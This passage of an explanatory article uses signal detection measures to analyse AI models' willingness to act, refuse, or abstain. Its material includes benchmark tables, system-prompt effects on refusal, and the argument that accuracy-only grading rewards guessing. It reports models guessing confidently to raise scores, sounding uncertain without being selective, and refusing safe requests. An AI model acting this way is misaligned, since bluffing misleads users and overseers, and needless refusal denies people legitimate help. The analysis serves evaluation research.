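| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 1.78 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 1.27 | −0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 1.32 | −0.76 |

GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at telling tasks with a problem from tasks without one (d′), and it was more inclined to act (c). It abstained correctly less often, but its d′ was higher because it carried out many more of the tasks that had no problem. A test made up only of tasks that call for abstention would therefore make it look worse at noticing problems. The evidence for the change in c is stronger, since the margins of error for c are clearly separate while those for d′ overlap slightly.

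DeepSeek's abstentions also fell, but its d′ hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards action would produce this pattern, but they did not examine how DeepSeek trained the models.

The share of pairs with both tasks correct is harder to inflate than accuracy on either task alone, since an agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero. It still depends on both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). DeepSeek's score fell by 4.5 points with almost no change in d′. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied for first, at 59.5 and 59.4 percent, although Gemini was much more inclined to act (c of −0.56 against −0.01).

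These results come from one run per task. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed between runs on 16.2 percent of the tasks that called for abstention, but its overall rate of correct abstention varied by less than 3 points. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what one model will do on a particular task.

System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can also move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied 13 models' refusals of harmful requests. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each in three degrees of clarity. For example, one kind prioritized refusing unsafe requests and another prioritized answering directly. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm,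 so a lower c means a model is more ready to refuse.

| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prompts | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Prompts with explicit conditions | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Explicit conditions and a rule for uncertain cases | 2.41 | 0.363 |

Clearer instructions made the models refuse more readily, with no statistically significant change in d′. The kind of prompt had a small effect on d′ and a much larger one on c. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts that emphasised refusal than with prompts that emphasised answering. Most of the variation in d′ was between models.

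The measurements have some weaknesses. To save money, the researchers gave the three leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for each of the other ten. Llama 3.1 8B classified the responses, and a person who checked 105 from the leading models agreed with the final labels on only 68.6 percent. Most disagreements were about responses that offered safe help, which the signal detection analysis counted as non-refusals.

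A prompt that tells a model to admit ignorance might likewise reduce true claims of familiarity along with false ones. This needs its own test, because refusing a dangerous request is different from denying knowledge of a book. The nearest evidence comes from Cacioli's factual questions, where a prompt that encouraged caution led the two instruction-trained models to refuse about 8 to 11 percent of the time and slightly lowered their sensitivity. But a prompt can sometimes raise sensitivity as well as caution. The strict instructions in *AgentAbstain* increased both Gemini 3 Flash's d′ and its caution.

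### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A model's threshold may also reflect how developers grade it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions instead of admitting they are unsure. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who choose between models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

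*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the birthday of its co-author Kalai as an example. A leading open-weight model was told to give the date only if it knew it, but gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under accuracy-only grading a guess has a slightly higher expected score than "I don't know". Chatbots also gave several wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, according to Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*. The dissertation is real, and the models supplied the false titles themselves.

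The proposed remedy is to penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI study links AI hallucinations to flawed testing incentives* summarises it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns 0. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. That is more than zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies an answer. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, more than 75 percent.

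The same rule can score models A, B and C, with 1 point for each real title claimed, a penalty for each foil claimed and 0 points for a denial. The last two columns show the highest expected score for each model if its sensitivity stayed the same but its threshold were optimal.

| Penalty for claiming a foil | A | B | C | Best for A or B | Best for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
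| 1 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 63 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | −20 | 42 | 13 |

Without a penalty, the best strategy is to claim all 200 titles, so a model can get full marks even if it can't tell real titles from foils at all. With a penalty of 3 points, B benefits from its caution. C would also benefit from being more cautious, which would raise its score from −20 to about 13. To score any higher, C would have to get better at distinguishing real titles from foils.

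The best threshold depends on the penalty, so a model needs to be told the penalty to set its threshold well. With equal numbers of real titles and foils, the best criterion is ln(k)/d′, where k is the penalty. For A and B, this is 0 when the penalty is 1 and about +0.61 when it is 3. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose, in a later version of the argument published in *Nature* in April 2026, that tests state their penalties. Such a test could also check whether a model adjusts its threshold when the penalty changes.

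The argument explains why guessing improves scores, but it doesn't establish how much of models' guessing comes from grading. Sadi and colleagues found evidence consistent with the argument. They removed an essential detail from 142 factual questions, for example by asking which tribe "this chief" belonged to without naming him. Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined in only 33.7 percent of cases. When they answered, 52.0 percent of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1 percent for the complete questions. But the researchers did not train models under different grading rules, so the same behaviour could come from learning to be helpful or from patterns in ordinary text.

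Llama 3.1 8B declined most of the short factual questions in HalluLens, although accuracy-only tests were already common when Meta trained it. Developers can evidently train a model to be cautious despite the incentive to guess. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

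A penalty works only if a model has some usable sign of when it is likely to be wrong, and the wording of its answers is a poor one. In Sadi and colleagues' study, the models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Counting a hedged wrong answer as a hit gives a d′ of 0.54 and a c of +0.95, so the models seldom hedged and were not very selective when they did. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model may learn to sound uncertain without changing its threshold for making assertions. A test should therefore apply its penalty to what the model claims, regardless of tone.

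### Factual tests with a penalty

AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model does not answer correctly.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 achieved the highest accuracy recorded on the benchmark up to then, 57 percent, but its hallucination rate was nearly 90 percent, according to the blog Live in the Future. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, with abstentions making up the rest. For GPT-5.5 those questions were 43 percent of the test, so it answered about 38 percent of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 5 percent. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would give it a net score of about 19 out of 100. A model with 45 percent right,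 10 percent wrong and 45 percent abstentions would score 35, despite answering fewer questions correctly.

Guessing alone is unlikely to produce GPT-5.5's 57 percent accuracy on difficult questions with many possible answers. More plausibly, the model knew a great deal and had a very low threshold for answering. Its results therefore don't establish the blog's conclusion that the highest-scoring models are the ones most willing to bluff. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, so these figures don't describe its current ones.

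This hallucination rate resembles a false-alarm rate, but each model's rate is calculated from a different set of questions. A model that answers more questions correctly is left with harder ones, on which it may guess more or less often than it would on easier ones. The benchmark also can't measure how many of a model's abstentions were on questions it could have answered. A set of foils avoids the first problem because every model is given the same items and can't have learned about any of them.

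The net score has the same limitation as the penalty of 1 in the imaginary test, where A and B both scored 60. Claude Mythos 5.1's score of 0.57 on the difficult factual questions in Anthropic's September 2026 system card could come from 57 percent right answers and no wrong ones, or from 75 percent right and 18 percent wrong. In the first case, the model would be far safer to rely on without checking, though it would answer many fewer questions.
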